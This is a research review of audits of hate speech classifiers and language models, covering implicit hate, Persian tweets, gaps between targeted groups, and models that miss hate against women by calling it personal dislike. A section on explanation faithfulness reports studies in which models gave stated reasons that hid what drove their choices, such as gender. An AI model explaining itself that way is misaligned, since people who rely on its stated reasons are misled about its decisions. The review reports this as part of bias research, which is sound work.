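| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
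| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | about 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Most hate in Civil Comments is explicit, while most in ToxiGen avoids slurs and insults. (The paper reports that OpenAI missed 33.2% of the hate in ToxiGen, but the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false-positive rate of 5.6% imply about 54%.) ToxiGen's machine-written texts may be unusually hard to classify, but the services also missed between 22% and 55% of the hate in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which is human-written and contains many stereotypes.

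Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Its AUC of 0.83 means it usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts still scored below the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold would catch more of them.

Jin and colleagues found a related pattern when they used a language model to rate how cold each sentence is towards a group and how incompetent it makes the group look. Perspective was most accurate on extreme sentences and did poorly on mild stereotypes.

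The dataset in *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) contains 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, of which 31% are hateful. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. The paper distinguishes between two kinds of indirect wording. One is implicit hate, such as a tweet that asks Iran's clerics what colour of rope they prefer, meaning the rope to hang them with. The other is an implicit target, a group that the tweet attacks without naming it.

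Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned on the tweets, both had an average F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but on implicit hate Llama 3 scored 3 and Gemma 3 scored 6. (A table in the paper gives 4.4 and 6.2.) Only 7% of the hateful tweets are implicit, which leaves roughly 43 in the test data, so the exact scores are uncertain, but chance alone can't explain a drop from 84 to 6.

Implicit hate made up about 31% of the hate that Llama 3 missed and 22% of the hate that GPT-5 missed without any training on the dataset. Bokaei and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is better at finding implicit hate, but it may be no better than Llama 3. GPT-5's share would also be lower if it missed more explicit hate, and its recall was lower, at 68% against Llama 3's 79%. If these figures describe the hateful tweets alone, the implicit hate that GPT-5 missed was about 7% of all hate (0.22 × 32%),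 which is practically all the implicit hate there was.

Implicit targets are much more common, occurring in 35% of the hateful tweets. They account for about 58% of Llama 3's errors in naming the target, so Llama 3 is about 2.6 times as likely to get the target wrong when the tweet doesn't name the group as when it does. One tweet about Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protests in Iran in 2022, swears at the people responsible and asks what they did "to this girl". The tweet attacks the regime, but Llama 3 labelled the target as gender.

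The next table shows how well the two models identified the target of tweets already known to be hateful:

| Target | Share of hate | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall | Llama 3 precision | Llama 3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76.5% | 96.3% | 32.7% | 84.6% | 96.2% |
| Religion | 6.4% | 14.5% | 81.2% | 65.1% | 32.7% |
| Nationality | 4.9% | 7.3% | 60.7% | 43.4% | 8.2% |
| Occupation | 3.5% | 5.5% | 60.4% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
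| Ethnicity | 2.3% | 4.7% | 60.1% | 15.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender | 1.9% | 22.4% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 13.1% |
| Other | 4.6% | 30.5% | 22.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% |

Llama 3 labelled most tweets "politics". Its F1 for politics was 90, but always answering "politics" would score about 87. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and assigned too many targets. Its precision and recall imply that it chose "ethnicity" for roughly 29% of the tweets, although only about 2% attack an ethnic group. The two models' macro-F1 scores are close, 24 for GPT-5 and 26 for Llama 3, so they don't show this difference.

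Annotators may have made some of the errors. Their agreement on targets was moderate (a kappa of 0.60), and one example in the paper is an attack on gay people labeled "ethnicity".

### The same sentence in seven systems

*xList-Hate* notes in its review of earlier work that LLMs often disagree markedly about the same content. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured how much this disagreement depends on the targeted group. The study paired each of 125 groups with the same hostile phrases and calls to action, producing 7,668 hateful sentences per group. Seven systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, Perspective API, and four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

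| Group in the sentence | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| The most severe anti-Black slur | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Asians | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Christians | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| "Woke people" | 0.42 | 0.94 |

Average scores across all systems were highest for groups defined by sexual orientation (0.82), race (0.79) and gender (0.77). They were lowest for groups defined by class (0.58), education or ideology (both 0.56), and for interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.50). The low score for activists isn't necessarily bias, because most definitions of hate speech don't cover attacks on them. The averages mix neutral names with slurs, so they don't show the effect of simply mentioning a group.

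These scores are also not error rates. OpenAI's tool flags a sentence when its score reaches about 0.40 and Mistral's when it reaches about 0.63, so different scores can lead to the same decision. For the general LLMs, the researchers estimated the score at which each model's answer switches from "not hateful" to "hateful". This threshold varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians. A model can therefore treat groups differently in the score, in the decision or in both.

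The systems also disagreed about positive statements. Mistral's tool scored those about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02. The two researchers are now comparing the systems with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work. The study shows how much the systems disagree, but not yet which of them is right. All seven systems date from 2025 or earlier.

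### Why errors differ between groups

Abuse of some groups rarely appears in training data. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024) reviewed 492 datasets and found that 38% cover race, 35% gender and 32% religion, but few cover disability, age or class. A classifier can do better when trained on many examples of hate against another group than on fewer examples of hate against the group it is tested on. In 2022, Yoder and colleagues tested small BERT-type classifiers on hate against men. The one trained on hate against women had an F1 of 59, while the one trained on hate against men, with about a fifteenth of the training data, had an F1 of 47. But scarcity can't explain every error, since many datasets cover gender and classifiers still miss a lot of hate against women.

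Hate against each group also has its own vocabulary. In the same study, "oven" and "gas" were typical of antisemitic posts, and "bathroom" of posts against LGBTQ+ people. Learning the first two words doesn't help a classifier detect hate in a post about bathrooms. The classifier trained on antisemitism had an F1 of 80 on antisemitic posts and 18 on anti-LGBTQ+ posts. Classifiers transferred better between related groups. One trained on hate against Muslims and Arabs had an F1 of 57 on antisemitism. Today's LLMs have processed far more text about every group, so these results are mostly of historical interest, but they help explain the Persian errors, where a model has to know what offering someone a rope means.

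Classifiers can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. Among the *HateXplain* sentences that Hartmann and colleagues used for their word swaps, 97% of those with a word such as "Muslim" were hateful, compared with 71% of those with a word such as "woman". A model that used only the presence of "Muslim" would minimise its training loss by giving a sentence with that word a 97% probability of being hateful. It would then score "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread" far above a threshold of 0.5, unless it also learned to lower the score based on the other words. Companies don't publish their training data, so we can't be sure this happened in their services, but it fits the results of the word swaps.

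Relying on names also makes models miss abuse, because they have less evidence when a post uses an unfamiliar insult for a group or only hints at its target. When Bokaei and colleagues masked the names of people, places and organizations in the Persian tweets, Llama 3's recall on religious targets fell from 33% to 12%.

Reclaimed slurs cause a different problem, because the text often doesn't show who is speaking. "All queers are great people" can be a proud statement by a queer person or a sneer by someone else. In the study by Fasching and Lelkes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored positive sentences with slurs against Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's tool scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Neither model's scores can be right for every speaker. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) points out that human annotators disagree about reclaimed slurs too. Telling a model who is speaking may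 not solve the problem. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's identity can change an LLM's verdict, more often for some ethnicities than for others, though larger models were more robust.

Counter-speech often repeats the hateful words it objects to. "It's disgusting to call Muslims vermin" contains the name of a group, an insult and an expression of disgust. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o label the emotions in the GPT-HateCheck sentences and compared accuracy on the harmless ones:

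| Model | Harmless, positive emotion | Harmless, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 91% | 32% |
| ToxDect | 85% | 48% |
| Perspective | 95% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 94% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 98% | 94% |

HateBERT wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless sentences that express sadness, anger or other negative emotions. The larger Llama Guard flagged only 6% of them, so this error seems much less common in newer models.

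Hartmann and colleagues sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen by hand to estimate how common each cause of error is. They used SHAP, which hides words one after another to estimate how much each contributes to the classifier's score.

| Error | Cause | Share, lowest to highest service |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Description of hateful events or views | 9–35% |
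| False positive | Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
| False positive | Slur without hateful intent | 5–23% |
| False positive | Reclaimed slur | 0–10% |
| False positive | Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| False positive | Dialect, such as African American English | 1–7% |
| Miss | Implicit hate | 19–28% |
| Miss | Unusual name for the group | 8–15% |
| Miss | Positive words | 4–9% |

These shares depend on what the datasets contain, so reclaimed slurs may cause more errors on a platform where many people use them. The coders also thought the dataset's label was wrong, or couldn't decide, for 11% to 24% of the false positives and 19% to 30% of the misses, so a sizeable share of the errors counted in such audits may not be real errors.

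### Findings that hold across studies

| Finding | Where it holds | Where it doesn't, or is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Naming gay people raises scores | All five models of Jin and colleagues and all five services of Hartmann and colleagues | – |
| Naming Muslims raises scores | All five models and most of the services | Google's service |
| Classifiers miss indirect hate | All five services, and Llama 3 and Gemma 3 in Persian | The rate varies widely with the service and threshold |
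| Classifiers miss hate against disabled people | Most models and services | The larger Llama Guard, with a recall of 93% |
| Classifiers miss hate against women | All five models of Jin and colleagues, to varying degrees | The commercial audit, by pinned AUC |
| Classifiers flag counter-speech or harmless anger | HateBERT and ToxDect, and to some extent all the services | The larger Llama Guard |
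| A slur makes a friendly sentence hateful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool | OpenAI's tool |
| Scores are lower for class and ideology than for race | The average of the seven systems of Fasching and Lelkes | The gap depends on the system and the group |

The first three findings are the safest to act on because they recur in studies with different models and texts. A claim that classifiers protect one group worst needs a named model, dataset and threshold.

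### Should attacks on dominant groups count equally?

What counts as a classifier error depends partly on whether "Christians are vermin" is as bad as "Muslims are vermin" in a mostly Christian country, and people disagree about that.

The best argument for treating hate against marginalized groups differently from hate against dominant groups is that the former draws on a history of violence and exclusion. Yoder and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Butler and the linguist Robin Lakoff for this view. A threat frightens people more if others have carried it out before, and members of a powerful group can usually rely on courts, employers and neighbours to side with them. Waldron's theory of dignity also supports this, because a group whose standing is secure has less to lose. Annotators seem to agree to some extent, since in one dataset they rated hate against dominant groups as less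 severe on average. In 2020 *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook would police anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than comments against white people.

The best argument for a single standard is that a rule against attacking people for their race should protect people of every race. Users can then predict what the rule forbids, and are more likely to accept it when it restricts them. Fasching and Lelkes worry that moderation looks arbitrary when the same content gets different results. Separate standards for dominant and other groups would also require someone to decide which groups are dominant. Christians are a majority in the United States and a small minority in Pakistan, and a classifier may not have information about where a post comes from.

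The typical vocabulary in Yoder and colleagues' data strengthens this second argument. Much of the hate against white people used words such as "redneck" and "trash", which demean poor people, or a slur for white women with Black partners. The Ku Klux Klan has long attacked Catholics, although Christians are a dominant group. A rule that exempted attacks on white people or Christians would leave poor white people, white women with Black partners, and Catholics unprotected.

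The same researchers tested whether hate against dominant groups is different enough from other hate to confuse classifiers. Removing it from the training and test data improved results significantly in two of seven datasets, but removing hate against other groups that were targeted about as often also improved results in two. In *Hating who?*, an article about the study, Yoder (2022) concludes that the difference probably lies in how people who know the social context interpret such hate. This suggests that one classifier can handle both kinds, but it doesn't show whether classifiers are equally accurate on each.

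The two arguments partly concern different decisions. A group's history is a good reason to review attacks on it sooner or punish them more severely, while consistency is a good reason to apply the same label. A platform could therefore label both kinds of attack as hate but prioritize them differently. That compromise won't satisfy people who think insults against a dominant group aren't hate speech at all.

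Suppose 100 posts dehumanize white people and a classifier flags 60 of them. The three positions lead to different readings of the same result:

| Position | Correct decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standard | 60 | 40 misses |
| Same label, lower priority | 60 | 40 misses, each less serious than a miss for a marginalized group |
| Not hate speech | 40 | 60 false positives |

The dispute matters much less for harmless posts. People on either side can agree that "Being Muslim is fun" shouldn't score higher than "Being Christian is fun", so the audit's word swaps on harmless sentences are informative under any of the three positions. For hateful posts, Hartmann and colleagues measured error rates only for marginalized groups, so their results can't show whether the services miss more hate against Christians than against Muslims. Fasching and Lelkes included both dominant and marginalized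 groups. In their data, a lower score for an attack on Christians than for the same attack on Muslims would be a bias under an equal standard, but could be correct under an unequal one.

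## When a model reads hate against a group as a dispute with one person

Language models sometimes miss hate against women and explain that the writer merely dislikes one person. If this explanation reflects why the model missed the hate, the model has mistaken an attack on an identity group for a personal quarrel, an error that mainly affects one group. Wang and Song looked for this error by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the labels and explanations that four models gave.

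### Four accurate models with uneven misses

The researchers ran all 3,728 *HateCheck* cases through the four models in September 2026. They prompted each model for a label, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a brief reason, without defining hate speech. The models did well overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless texts left unflagged, was at least 0.953.

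The results were less even on the 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups. The last two columns of the table show each group's excess false-negative rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The excess rate is the group's miss rate minus the average for the other six on the same sentences.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the label depends on the group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
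|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

DeepSeek has the best overall score and the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax has the lowest score and almost no gap.

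Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, and in 30 of these cases it correctly labelled the same sentence about at least one other group. It made this kind of error on 15 sentences about immigrants and, judging by the published rates, on only three or four about the other five groups combined. Catching all 30 sentences about women would have raised Hy4's balanced accuracy by only about 0.006, so the overall score doesn't reveal the problem.

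Most of the missed sentences are overtly hateful. Eight express strong dislike, four use profanity, and three describe women in very negative terms, such as "Women are just so sickening." Another nine contain altered spellings. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together (across all groups, the correlation between errors on such pairs was 0.55). The misses are therefore systematic, but the 30 misses aren't independent evidence, so the interval for Hy4 is probably somewhat too narrow.

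Testing four models on seven groups makes 28 comparisons, so one or two could look significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here because one of the BERT models tested in 2021 had already done far worse on women than on any other group.

### Comparing the stated reasons

For each missed sentence, Wang and Song compared the model's reason with its reasons for the correctly labelled versions of the same template. These are three of the pairs:

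| Model | Missed sentence and reason | Reason for the same sentence about trans people |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | "I really can't stand women like you", because it shows "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |
| DeepSeek | "I have so much disdain for these women", because it "does not include a protected characteristic target" | "strong disdain toward transgender people as a group" |
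| GLM | "I really am just going to murder that woman", because it is a "hyperbolic expression of frustration targeting an individual" | "explicit threat of violence targeting a trans person" |

To count such pairs, a program searched each reason for two sets of phrases. The first set contains phrases about protected status, such as "as a group" or "based on" followed by a trait like religion. The second set contains denials that the sentence targets a protected group and phrases that make the matter personal, such as "personal dislike" or "an individual". A template shows a contrast if the reason for the missed sentence contains a phrase from the second set and the reason for at least one correctly classified version contains a phrase from the first.

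| Model and missed group | Templates | Denial or personal phrase, missed sentences | Denial or personal phrase, correct versions | Templates with a contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 30 | 73% | 4% | 22 |
| DeepSeek, women | 16 | 56% | 7% | 9 |
| GLM, women | 6 | 67% | 6% | 4 |
| MiniMax, women | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 15 | 60% | 5% | 9 |

The count of 22 combines several kinds of mistake. In Hy4's reason for "women like you", the target is one person, although the ground is gender. DeepSeek's reason for "these women" gets the ground wrong, because it is that no protected characteristic is involved. For the same sentence, Hy4 correctly identified a group, describing "personal dislike toward a group of women", but set the bar for hate too high, adding that the text lacked dehumanizing or violent content. Only the first mistake is strictly a confusion between a group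 and a person, and the keyword count doesn't measure how common it is.

When the target was immigrants, Hy4 more often treated hostility as political comment. It treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as a comment on immigration policy. That reading is at least possible for immigrants, but it would be much harder to defend if the sentence named Muslims or disabled people.

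### Adding a definition that lists sex

A vague prompt might have caused the gap, so Wang and Song added *HateCheck*'s definition to it and reran the 2,947 sentences from the shared templates. The definition lists both sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's barely changed (1.6 to 1.5). Neither of the larger changes is statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition leaves the gap unchanged, but that conclusion is too strong for DeepSeek. The interval for its change runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have removed most of the gap or none of it.

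The reasons changed less than the number of misses did. DeepSeek had nine misses left, but eight still showed the contrast, as did 20 of Hy4's remaining 27. DeepSeek now labelled the threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful on the grounds that it didn't target her for being a member of a protected group, a reason that closely follows the definition's wording. It labelled the same threat hateful for all six other groups.

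The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. Its excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences it had caught before, with the stated reason that the definition doesn't list immigrants. *HateCheck*'s developers count immigrants under national origin, which the definition does list, but someone reading it literally could disagree.

Wang and Song infer that models strictly follow what a definition leaves out but resist what it includes. The evidence for the first half comes from one model's treatment of one group, which is too little to establish a general pattern. It is still a good reason for a platform to name in the prompt every group it wants to protect.

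Definitions don't reliably improve overall scores either. In the tests by Melis and colleagues, *HateCheck*'s definition lowered Llama 3's macro-F1 on the benchmark from 0.848 to 0.767 and Mistral's from 0.786 to 0.751, but raised Flan-T5's from 0.722 to 0.760.

### Abuse of individuals labelled as hate

The same four models also made the opposite error. If their mistakes were independent within each of the benchmark's 29 tests, all four would misclassify about three cases. Wang and Song found 26 such cases. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or other targets without protected status, such as "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed". All four models labelled them hateful, but *HateCheck* does not.

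The researchers conclude that the models apply a broader concept of hate than the benchmark does. That is true of these sentences, but the models agreed on the wrong label for only one in eight of the benchmark's 192 cases of abuse against unprotected targets.

To avoid these errors, a developer could tell the model that personal attacks aren't hate speech. Melis and colleagues tried a definition with an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. With this definition, Mistral misclassified 23% of misleading non-hateful sentences, compared with 35% with no definition, but it missed 29% of hate with altered spelling, up from 21%. Such an exception could be risky for hate against women, since some models already treat it as personal dislike.

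Some apparent false-positive gaps between groups shrank when the sentences about each group had the same wording. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates that exist for every group, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points (0.2 to 7.8).

Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which account for eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people and don't appear in the shared templates. At most five sentences account for the remaining gap. Wang and Song are right that the mix of sentences explains much of the original difference, but 96 templates are too few to rule out a moderate gap.

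### Must "that woman" and "that trans person" get the same label?

GLM labelled a threat to murder "that trans person" hateful, but not the same threat against "that woman". The label for the second threat is defensible on its own, because "woman" may merely identify the victim. But apart from the words for the victim, nothing in either threat suggests a motive. A platform could sensibly decide that naming the victim's group makes both threats hate speech, or that it isn't enough evidence and both are personal threats, but either rule would give the two threats the same label.

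Ordinary English usage provides a decent defence of the model. People say "that woman" about any female stranger, while someone who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a fact they could have left out. That choice is some evidence of motive, so a careful reader might suspect hostility to the group in a threat against "that trans person" but not in one against "that woman". This difference in usage could also explain why women stand out from the other six groups, none of which has such an everyday word for one of its members.

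The defence works for some of the misses but not the plainest ones. "Women are just so sickening" refers to nobody in particular, and Hy4 still missed it. "Women like you" and "trans people like you" each address one person but insult a kind of woman or trans person.

GLM's labels don't follow a consistent rule about personal threats either. Like the other three models, it labelled "She should be killed" hateful, which names no group except through the pronoun, but it didn't flag the threat to "that woman". A rule that excluded personal threats from hate speech, or one that included all death threats, would give both sentences the same label.

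Adding men to the test would help show how much the defence explains. "That man" is as ordinary as "that woman", so if ordinary usage explains the labels, models should treat threats to the two alike and also not flag "I really can't stand men like you". If they flag the sentences about men but not those about women, ordinary usage can't be the explanation.

### How far to trust a model's reasons

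Wang and Song treat the reasons models give as stated criteria, not as a record of how they arrive at a label. This caution is necessary. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

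The word "women" could likewise determine a model's label even when the model gives personal dislike as its reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that even step-by-step reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. In the hate speech test, the prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the models probably wrote the reason to fit a label they had already given.

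Still, reasons carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five models predict how 18 others would answer slightly altered questions, with and without seeing the explanations for their original answers. They measured the benefit as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations delivered 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

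Editing the input is a better test of a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this thousands of times. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed two parameters. They also tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable form, and none helped another model predict which edits would change an answer.

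Swapping the group in a template is this kind of edit, so the excess misses are good evidence that the group's name affects the label, whatever the stated reasons are. Testing the personal reading would take a second edit, such as changing "women like you" to "all women". If Hy4 flagged the new sentence, its stated reason would be much more believable.

The keyword coding could exaggerate the contrast because, according to the published description, it counts "toward a woman" as a personal phrase but apparently not "toward a trans person". The samples are also small. Hy4's 22 of 30 gives an approximate 95% interval of 56% to 86%, and GLM's four of six gives 30% to 90%. The contrast in Hy4's reasons is too large for these problems to explain entirely, but GLM's figures add little beyond examples.

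### Do models from other developers make the same error?

All four models come from Chinese developers, and the test used English sentences written with British, German and American concerns in mind. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024) provide some evidence from elsewhere in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on *HateCheck* in 2023 and reported an "error rate" of 47.6% for women. This must be women's share of the misses, because the model caught 98% of the hateful cases overall and the figures for the seven groups add up to almost 100%. The figures fit 30 misses about women out of 63, compared with nine if the misses were split evenly among the groups.

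Kumarage and colleagues also report more errors on hate directed at individuals than on hate against groups in general. This would fit a model that mistakes some hate for a personal dispute. But the two printed error rates, 0.6% and 0.3%, are too low to match a recall of 98%, so they are weak evidence.

More recent results support this, although the tests did not hold the wording fixed. Debevc and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 3. Averaged over the eight models, AUC was lowest for hate against women, at 0.57, and highest for hate against LGBTQ+ people, at 0.69. The scores for hate against Black people, Muslims and white people were within 0.02 of the score for women, so it means little that women came last. The largest Gemma model detected 59% of the hate against women and 96% of the hate against LGBTQ+ people.

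*PersonaHate* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Meta's Llama Guard 3, whose recall was 77.3% for hate based on gender and 80.6% overall. Its recall for hate based on sexuality was lower, at 73.0%.

Similar explanations appear with real comments. *Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find sexist and misogynistic comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and counted 103 false negatives out of 440 cases. In one, the model explained its label by calling the comment a "playful remark without gendered or harmful context". Without the same comments about another group, we can't tell whether GPT-4o applies a stricter standard to sexism or misses mild insults of every kind.

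None of this shows that models from other developers fail to flag otherwise identical sentences only when the target is women. The evidence that these models miss a lot of misogyny is stronger than the evidence about why they miss it.

Wang and Song call the problem structural because it has persisted since 2021 through several generations of models. But MiniMax had almost no gap, and Perspective API was as accurate on women as on other groups in *HateCheck*'s 2020 tests. Developers can evidently avoid the error, though nobody has shown which part of training prevents it.

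### Undercounted misogyny and the wrong rule

A researcher who used Hy4 to compare hate against different groups would probably undercount misogyny. If Hy4's miss rates on the templates held for real posts, it would miss about 83 more of every 1,000 posts attacking women than of every 1,000 attacking another group, on average. Real posts are more varied than templates, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

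A model's total count of hateful posts could be correct even if its breakdown by target is wrong. If it misses 83 misogynistic posts and wrongly counts 83 personal insults as hate, it gets the total right but undercounts misogyny. To correct the breakdown, researchers would have to label a random sample of posts by hand, including some the model classified as harmless, and estimate recall and precision for each group.

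Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would be of limited help. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers didn't differ systematically between groups, and MiniMax's confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. If reviewers see such a post with the model's reason, the word "personal" may also sway them.

On a platform with separate rules for hate and harassment, this error can put a post under the wrong rule. "Women are just so sickening" has no individual recipient who could complain, so a harassment rule designed for individual victims may not cover it.

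The opposite error sends "You are human garbage" to moderators who handle hate speech. They may find no protected characteristic and close the case.
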